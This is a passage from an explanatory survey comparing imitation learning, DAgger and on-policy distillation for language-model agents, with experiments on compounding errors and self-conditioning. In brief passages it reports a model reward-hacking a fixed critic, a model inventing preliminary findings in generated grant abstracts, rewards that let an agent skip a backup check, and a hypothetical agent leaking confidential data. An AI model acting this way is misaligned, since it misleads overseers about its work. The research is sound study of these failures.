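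This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. When the summaries were only two words long, the advantage shrank to about one point. When summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular reference summary, which a judge would have to know and could therefore copy, there was no advantage. Other explanations fit the results less well. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, although it should have helped if the advantage came from extra samples making optimization easier.

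Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but they didn't test any. For an agent, the argument is strongest where success is easy to recognize, as when a program passes its tests. It is weaker where assessing an action takes as much judgment as carrying it out, as when deciding how much to tell a customer about someone else's complaint.

### Tests on language models

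Two recent methods train a language model on a reward learned from example answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model as both policy and critic. The critic compares a demonstrator's answer with the policy's and either picks which one is the demonstrator's or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge to estimate the probability that an answer came from the examples. The table compares each method's accuracy with that of SFT on the same answers and that of reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers.

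| Task | Test by | SFT | Learned reward | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 | Cai and colleagues | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (7-billion-parameter model) | Cai and colleagues | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
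| Chemical formulas from molecular structures | Bou and colleagues | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The learned reward performs nearly as well as the checking program and sometimes better, though Bou and colleagues gave it more training steps and report its results with their largest or nearly largest judges. With a smaller judge, accuracy on the code puzzles was 71.8%. SFT clearly won on the chemistry task, where step-by-step reasoning may matter less.

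The comparison with SFT isn't a clean test of compounding errors. The examples contained answers without reasoning, so SFT taught the models to answer at once, while models trained with the learned reward could reason first. Cai and colleagues found that their model learned to recover from its own mistakes, which no example had shown. It would try a combination of numbers and go back when the result was too high. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the SFT model's accuracy stayed at 40.7%. But each task consists of one question and one answer, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that takes hundreds of actions with lasting effects.

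A critic can also learn the wrong difference between demonstrator and learner. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a plain classifier trained to tell them apart tends to pick up style instead of the quality of reasoning. Its method therefore counts the learner's attempts as good examples if they reach the demonstrator's answer, and adds demonstrations with deliberate errors as bad ones. A learner can also exploit a critic that isn't updated, which is a form of reward hacking. When Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts against a fixed critic, 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Continuing to train the critic prevented this collapse.

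Their hardest task was to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Biomedical researchers shown a real abstract and a generated one mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. As training went on, the hypotheses in the generated abstracts were increasingly based on preliminary findings, which the model must have made up because it had none. Real applicants are supposed to report work they have done, but a judge that sees only a title and an abstract can't tell whether the work took place. The model matched its demonstrators on everything the judge could see, but not on honesty about past experiments.

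Developers can combine a learned reward with a check on the result. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this with a critic trained on human demonstrations, so that an answer has to be correct and also resemble what a person would write. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from a single reference solution per task instead of learning one. Another language model can extract the intermediate results from the solution, and the policy is rewarded for each one it reaches. This helps on long tasks because complete successes are rare. If a task has 50 stages and the policy has an 80% chance of passing each, it finishes about once in 70,000 attempts, so a reward for the final answer alone provides almost nothing to learn from. The method made progress on mathematics problems where training on the final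 answer had made none.

Fu and colleagues give the policy full credit for every earlier stage once it reaches the goal by any route, to keep it from collecting intermediate results without finishing. The best policies are then the same as under the outcome reward, and the policy may find a shorter solution than the demonstrator's. A shorter solution is an improvement for a proof. But if the demonstration is an engineer's database migration in which one stage is checking the backup, an agent that skips the check and finishes the migration earns the same reward as one that checks the backup first.

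## Measurements of how language models' errors grow over long tasks

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. If every step is right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result, the probability of success after t steps is pᵗ. Success falls to one half when

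t = ln 2 / (−ln p)

which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. Anyone who needs more than even odds gets much less. At p = 0.999, the chance of success is already down to 99% after 10 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula pᵗ assumes the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself, so any error makes the whole task fail. The H² bound also allows one error to ruin every later step, but it applies to the total damage, whereas pᵗ is only the probability that no error has happened.

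The second assumption is clearly wrong if a step is a token. Under it, an agent that deviates from its demonstrator once in a thousand tokens would finish a 20,000-token task about twice in a billion attempts. But most of those deviations are harmless, and the agent can fix some of the others. So p has to be the probability of avoiding a serious mistake that the agent never repairs, and a model's accuracy at predicting the next token doesn't give that probability.

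Sinha and colleagues also solve the formula for step accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a model needs a step accuracy of 98.92% to have a 50% chance of completing a 64-step task, 99.46% for 128 steps, and 99.73% for 256. Each doubling of task length requires about half as much improvement as the one before, so a test of single steps can make progress look slow even while the length of task the model can manage keeps doubling.

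### The running-sum experiment

To find out whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

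All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which doesn't fit a model that hardly ever gets the first turn wrong.

Because a running total carries old mistakes forward, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. This way, each mistake counted only once. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

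One possible cause is the amount of text in the input. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) warns that researchers often confuse the length of a task with the length of text a model can handle, although a task can have many steps and little text. The other possible cause is that seeing its own earlier mistakes in the input leads the model to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

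When Sinha and colleagues gave models a completely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long tasks better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Like the other models, they got worse when the history contained errors, and this effect, called self-conditioning, tended to increase with model size.

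This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, though it would be odd if the trouble were a lack of ability. In a worksheet with six wrong answers, the seventh is more likely than usual to be wrong, and a better predictor will account for this. Sinha and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which the model drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". If they are right, self-conditioning is closer to the problem of the car that keeps braking because it has just braked than to ALVINN's problem, which was a lack of examples. A language model may have read thousands of examples of what careless people write after a mistake, and would be copying them.

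### What removes self-conditioning

Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may shift a model away from producing the most likely continuation and toward getting the answer right. The effect may also arise because the software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the models presumably added up the words again from the beginning.

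Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Telling models to check their previous total before each new word was not enough either. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns was simpler and worked better. This suits the task because the last total contains everything the model needs.

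Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would make about one error every 9,750 steps. These models are from 2025, and newer ones are presumably better.

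The remedy is less convincing for agents that act on the world. A model can discard a wrong total and start again from the original list of words, but an agent that overwrote a file in turn 12 has to work with the changed file in turn 13, however carefully it reasons.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic settings by reading an existing collection of annotated failures. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because judging whether a step is correct is subjective. The collection also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents make the same kind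 of mistake and then recover.

### Errors that persist and errors that multiply

A more recent experiment shows that a single error rate can combine several different kinds of error. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records that it processed one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs and repeated the runs on a second machine.

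The counter never failed in 8,000 steps on either machine. Copying and adding went wrong in about 0.4% of steps on the first machine, with no clear trend. But the rate at which runs made their first duplicate error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Part of that rise comes from the task getting harder, since a repeat that comes 300 steps after the original can't occur before step 300. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, which occurred in both halves, the model missed 7 out of 120 in the first half and 4 out of 100 in the second, so it didn't get worse. But it reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with. Self-conditioning can't easily explain the whole rise either. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, duplicate errors still rose from 3 in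 2,682 to 5 in 385, although eight errors are weak evidence.

Next, around step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own lines to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before every message, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

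Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count those wrong lines as correct, because each one adds 1 to the line before. The instructions had also asked the model to carry its count forward, so continuing from the previous line was reasonable. The single error persisted without producing new ones, whereas errors in the running sum made new errors more likely. These problems need different remedies, because periodic correction from a reliable source stops an error from persisting but doesn't by itself lower the rate of new errors.

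The counter also failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, while copying and adding showed no clear change. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors but made the counter fail in every run. Developers often give agents extra notes and search results to help them on long tasks, and this evidence suggests they should check whether those additions cause other errors.

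In a test of 200 steps with irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without an exact reminder of the count and in none with it. Filler text of the same length didn't help, and the model lost count in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs where it could be tested, the model returned to the right count for at least five steps in 8, but later lost it again in 4 of those. A real agent would have to get the reminder from a source with the correct count, such as a program that counts the records. These results come from one small model on one artificial task, so the specific numbers shouldn't be applied to other systems.

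According to Serval's summary, Laban and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. Users would see this if the first error persisted, but they could equally see it if the model made new errors on top of the first.

### Success on realistic tasks

Agents now often finish a day's work, which they could hardly do if errors always persisted or multiplied. The nonprofit METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was 59 minutes in March 2025, according to *How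 to game the METR plot*.

METR's horizon measures a task by how long it takes a person, whereas H is the number of decisions in the task. Two tasks that each take a person three hours can require very different numbers of turns, and may not be equally difficult. The score also depends on the harness, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from the model. The harness is the software that runs the model's tools, summarizes its history and retries failed steps, and the same model can complete longer tasks in a better one.

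The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early results relied on only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

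Real work is also messier than these tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

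These gaps are a reason to doubt that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do every 27-hour job. They are weaker evidence about whether errors compound, because an agent may fail at messy work from the first step.

### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

METR's data can also test LeCun's formula more directly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant hazard fitted the earlier data well. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, where minutes are counted by how long a human would need. With a constant hazard, an agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. With a half-life of 27 hours, a fatal failure would come about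 once in every 39 hours of human work.

Ord has since abandoned this as the best description. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated February 2026, he accepts another researcher's finding that a slightly more general formula fits better:

success = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. A k above 1 would mean that failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, and a k below 1 means that it becomes less likely. Every model tested had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the people who did the same tasks had a k of about 0.37. The table applies the formula to agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

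| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than LeCun's formula would predict from their 50% horizon, but worse on short ones. If self-conditioning dominated, we would expect roughly the opposite, since each error would make later errors more likely, which should push k above 1.

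This doesn't mean that agents become more reliable as they work. The analysis compares short tasks with long ones and does not track when each run goes wrong. Suppose half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a 10% chance of failure per step, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The average chance of failure at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining runs is 2.2%, although no individual run has become more reliable. Self-conditioning could occur in many runs without showing up in the aggregate results.

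The data is also poor at the level of reliability that matters most for unsupervised work. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the longest task it completes 99% of the time would take a person about 23 minutes if the hazard is constant, and less than a minute and a half if the hazard declines with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits about as well as the declining-hazard formula, but their estimates of the task length at 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that these figures are deeply uncertain.

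Averages can hide large differences between runs of the same model. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. The same model may make a steady profit in one run and break down in another, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule, and it rarely recovers. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up. Serval saw a hint of similar variation in the largest model he tested, with 32 billion parameters. Of its 20 runs, 5 went wrong within 25 steps and 6 never did.

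An agent whose failures are concentrated in some runs can have the same average failure rate as one whose failures are evenly spread, but it needs different precautions. If bad runs tend to stay bad, it may be better to stop one early and start again, provided its actions so far can be undone.

### Imitation and conduct in these measurements

None of these measurements isolates the effect of imitation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's horizons are therefore poor evidence that a model trained only on demonstrations could handle tasks of the same length. The same report describes much weaker results where judgment matters. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff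 rated none of them useful.

The comparison between Qwen3 with and without reasoning comes closest to isolating the effect of training, but it also changes the way the model answers. The models without reasoning were not trained only on demonstrations, since Qwen3's developers also use on-policy distillation. Sinha and colleagues wrote the mistakes that appear in the altered histories, so their experiment measures how a model responds to errors but not how often it would make them on its own. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model on demonstrations alone and another on its own attempts, then run both with the same tools.

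These measurements also cover very little of an agent's conduct. An agent keeping a running sum has no opportunity to deceive anyone, and an automatic check of a program's output doesn't cover what else the agent did along the way. Measuring whether an agent gradually drifts from the goal it was given requires separate experiments.

Longer horizons may expose more bad conduct. Suppose an agent makes an error that ends its run in one step out of 100, and leaks confidential information in one step out of 10,000. On a task long enough for one or the other to happen, the leak comes first about 1% of the time. If training cuts the fatal errors to one in 1,000 steps but doesn't change the leak rate, the leak comes first about 9% of the time. The agent leaks no more often per step, but its runs last longer, so more of them include a leak.

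## Experiments that compare offline demonstrations with on-policy training

Li and colleagues come close to the cleaner test, because they trained copies of the same model in different ways and ran them with the same tools. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter students and their 30-billion-parameter teacher were all Qwen3 models. Each task was a real bug report from an open-source project, and the agent had up to 100 turns to search the code, find the fault and submit a repair. A repair counted only if it passed the project's tests. The students trained on up to 2,338 such tasks. The final evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 tasks, 466 of which ran on the researchers' machines.

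For SFT, the teacher attempted every training task, and the student learned from the 684 attempts that passed. The DAgger version ran for five rounds of 512 tasks. On each turn, either the teacher or the student, chosen at random, acted. The teacher recorded what it would have done on every turn, no matter who acted, and the student trained on those records.

The teacher took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. This is a cautious form of DAgger, since the student never took more than about 40% of the turns. Even in the last three rounds, the student had only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The training data therefore covers isolated student mistakes much better than the long runs of mistakes that an unsupervised agent can make.

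In a second version, the student acted alone for a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the teacher finished the task. The table gives the share of the 466 tasks that each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successes | 22.9% | 23.4% |
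| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, one handover to the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement-learning result is not a fair measure of that method. Those students trained on only 293 tasks. They made eight attempts at each task and learned from the differences in outcome, so they learned nothing when all eight failed. A student with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time.

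Li and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough estimate from the number of tasks, assuming independent results, puts the standard error of the difference between two methods at just under 3 percentage points. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger one, and chance could easily produce either. DAgger's lead over SFT is 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one, or about 1.5 and 2.2 standard errors.

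Because the methods faced the same tasks, their results can be compared task by task, which is more sensitive than comparing totals. DAgger's lead of 18 tasks over on-policy distillation at 4 billion parameters would pass the usual significance test if the two students' results differed on fewer than about 84 tasks. But the published totals don't show how many differed, or how much results would vary with a second training run. DAgger probably beats SFT here, but it is uncertain whether it beats on-policy distillation. The half-point gap between on-policy distillation and SFT at 4 billion parameters is not evidence of a difference between them.

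The DAgger students also trained on more trajectories than the 684 used for SFT. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing the 4-billion-parameter students at equal numbers of training samples, on a subset of 100 test tasks. SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%. DAgger still did better, but a difference of seven tasks out of 100 is small.

### A direct measurement of learner-induced shift

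Li and colleagues also measured how far each student's choices were from the teacher's in states the student had reached itself, because higher scores alone don't show that learner-induced shift was the problem. They used a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log probability the student gave each token it wrote minus the log probability the teacher gives that token, averaged over the tokens. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities.

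Under SFT, the 4-billion-parameter student's divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both versions of DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Learner-induced shift would produce this pattern, because SFT kept improving the student's fit to the teacher's trajectories while the student's own trajectories moved away from them. Ordinary overfitting to a few hundred recordings could also produce it. Measuring divergence on fresh teacher trajectories would help distinguish these explanations, since overfitting should raise it there too.

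In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how the shift develops within a task. They ran two students and their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten coding tasks. Another model turned the transcript up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers measured the distance between each student's lists and the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that, although both students had trained on the teacher's trajectories. Two random samples of the teacher's own transcripts stayed close together throughout.

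This is good evidence that the student's states move away from the teacher's as a task goes on. It doesn't show how much of the movement is harmful, because a student that searches the files in a different order also produces a different transcript and may still find the bug.

### Letting the teacher take over

Lauffer and colleagues' training method resembles the single-handover version of DAgger. The student starts a task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the teacher takes over without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one example, the student fails to find a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then finds and repairs it. The student trains only on the teacher's part of the trajectory, and only if the final repair passes the tests. The method lacks DAgger's guarantee, partly because the teacher's actions produce every state after the handover.

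Their 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 complete teacher trajectories raised this to 36.0%. Replacing about a third of those with 961 handover trajectories raised it to 40.0%, or 20 more of the 500 tasks. That gap is also only about 1.3 standard errors by the same rough calculation, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' results on different models. Trajectories with later handovers seemed slightly more useful (32.6% for the latest third against 31% for the earliest), but that difference of eight tasks could well be chance.

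Training on the student's own turns hurt its performance. When Lauffer and colleagues included those turns, the 32-billion-parameter student fell back to 31.8%, almost where it began. Training it only on its own successful attempts made it considerably worse. So the benefit of on-policy data here came from the teacher's responses to the student's states.

Some of those successes included very poor behaviour. Agents would read a file piece by piece for 20 or more turns, or repeat the same command, and still pass the final tests because the task was easy. Such trajectories made up only 8.5% of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter student. On a smaller benchmark, the student's success rate was 17% when it was trained without them and 11% when it was trained with them, compared with 13.3% before this training.

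### Good predictions and failed runs

The sharpest contrast between accuracy on recordings and performance in use comes from a much longer task. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes built a simulated food wholesaler in which an agent buys stock every morning for 90 days (*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, 2026). They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on 65,235 tool calls from 44 profitable runs by leading models. Its average loss on held-out recordings fell from 0.499 to 0.273, so the typical probability it gave the recorded token rose from about 61% to 76%.

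The model then took over archived runs at day 60, from 24 different starting states. It stopped early in 17 of the 24 attempts because it wrote malformed tool calls or exceeded its output limit. It did not make more profit than the original run in any attempt.

Compounding errors would explain this, but Bansal and colleagues suggest another cause. The public recordings leave out the leading models' private reasoning, so the student learned to make about 25 calls a day without the thinking that had kept those calls consistent. If so, the problem was misspecified, as it would be for a model copying an engineer from a transcript that omits the engineer's conversations, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help.

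The researchers had more success with reinforcement learning that started from mornings in the archived runs, much as Swamy and colleagues start practice from demonstrated states. The student played on to day 90 and earned a reward if it beat the original run's profit. On a business not used in its training, the trained model withdrew its protection for customers about once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times before this training. Its average loss shrank from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of that improvement was $1,133. The model was newer and had different instructions, so the result can't be compared directly with the failed SFT.

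A student model can outperform its teacher when something other than the teacher checks the teacher's corrections. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that test hardware designs. The student wrote several drafts, the teacher revised the worst one, and the researchers used a simulator to select the revision that exercised the most additional parts of the design. In later stages the student also revised its own drafts. It reached a 69.2% pass rate, compared with 63.9% for its teacher, because it had copied only the teacher's better revisions. Each training example had just two steps, so the result provides little evidence about long tasks.

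### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation needs no written corrections. Thinking Machines Lab builds on a version that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2023.

1. The student answers a prompt, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a score, the teacher's log probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is +0.7.
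4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The average of this score over the student's tokens is the negative of the divergence that Li and colleagues measured, so the method directly reduces the student's divergence from the teacher in the states the student itself reaches.

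On-policy distillation also takes relatively little computation. Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 teacher-written answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from a trend, the Lab estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million answers and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" gives scores of 74.4% for on-policy distillation and 67.6% for reinforcement learning, which used ten times as many GPU hours.

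### Two ways of averaging teachers

The two forms of distillation also have different targets. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers. The analysis can also cover a single teacher if the student's starting version counts as a second one, as it effectively does when training limits how far the student may move from it.

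Training on the teachers' text leads the student towards an ordinary weighted average of their probabilities. On-policy distillation leads it towards a weighted geometric average, which raises each teacher's probability to the power of that teacher's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten possible answers, one of them correct. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and a second teacher, which has no information about the subject, gives every answer 10%. The ordinary average gives the correct answer 90%, and the geometric average gives it 98%. The second teacher lowers a confident expert's probability much less in the geometric average, which may be one reason on-policy distillation preserves earlier learning. If the expert gives the correct answer less than about 76%, the ordinary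 average gives it the higher probability.

A misleading teacher does more damage. If the second teacher gives the correct answer a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, the ordinary average is still 89%, but the geometric average falls to 38%. Ratios that small are not unusual for long answers. If a teacher assigns each token of the right answer 63% of the probability it assigns to the matching token of a wrong one, the ratio between the two answers falls to about 10⁻²⁰ after 100 tokens.

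Long answers can cause errors even when no teacher is misleading. In another of Di and colleagues' examples, the expert gives the correct first token a probability of 99%. After that token it always continues the same way, but after the wrong one it gives every continuation equal probability. The second teacher always guesses at random. The geometric average raises the share of unlikely answers, and far more of these follow the wrong first token. By their formula, the geometric average gives the correct first token a probability of 98% when the answer has one token, 85% when it has 40 and 11% when it has 100. The ordinary average gives it 94% at any length.

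This reversal happens only if training takes account of everything written after a token. Thinking Machines Lab's version scores each token by itself, so it would avoid this problem. The example illustrates a risk of the whole-answer objective more than a problem with existing systems.

### Where on-policy distillation goes wrong

On-policy distillation has a cold-start problem because a weak student fails most of its first attempts at a long task, so the teacher mostly scores trajectories that are unlikely to succeed. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student solved 13 of 100 test tasks with on-policy distillation and 20 with DAgger, in which the teacher took some of the turns and helped keep early attempts from going wrong. Starting with some SFT, as Thinking Machines Lab did, reduces the problem.

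Later parts of an answer also teach the student much less. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on only the first 30% of each answer did about as well as one trained on all of it, while a student trained on only the last 30% learned almost nothing. This is probably because the teacher's guidance is poor late in an answer. When the teacher took over a mathematics answer early, it was usually much more accurate than the student, but its accuracy fell toward the student's as the student wrote more of the answer before the takeover.

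A perfect demonstrator could ignore the flawed reasoning and start the problem again, but a real teacher model often continues from it and may not recover. Recoverability therefore depends on the demonstrator as well as on the environment.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as two mismatches, since both the student and the teacher do badly on text unlike the teacher's. In its method, the teacher watches the student write and, when the student goes too far wrong, returns to the last sound step and continues from there. The student then trains on its mistake followed by the correction. This improved average performance on reasoning tasks by about 3%.

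The same weakness can encourage repetition. The teacher scores each token given the text before it, and after a sentence has appeared five times, a sixth is quite likely. Repetition can therefore score well, although Thinking Machines Lab calls the score "unhackable" because a good score always means that the student's behaviour is likely under the teacher. Di and colleagues cite a separate 2026 paper by Fu and others, which found that teachers can reinforce repetitive or meaningless text in this way. Li and colleagues attribute 44.3% of the runs that never submitted a repair after on-policy distillation to repetitive loops, but such runs were only 1.5% of the total, so the figure describes about three runs out of 466.

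### Forgetting what the model could already do

Training a model for a new task can damage its existing abilities, which for an agent might include following instructions or declining harmful requests. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the damage from SFT with that from reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested each on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT clearly reduced them. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

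The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

In that small experiment, a network was trained to identify whether a picture showed an even or an odd digit, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even one. SFT trained the network on whichever correct labels the researchers had picked, while reinforcement learning reinforced the correct answers it was already likely to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Offline training can therefore preserve old abilities if the examples are close enough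 to what the model would do anyway, and on-policy training produces such examples automatically.

Thinking Machines Lab found that even fine-tuning a model on its own answers made it worse at following instructions, although these examples should match the model's behavior as closely as possible. The Lab suggests that random differences between batches change the model slightly, which makes its earlier answers off-policy.

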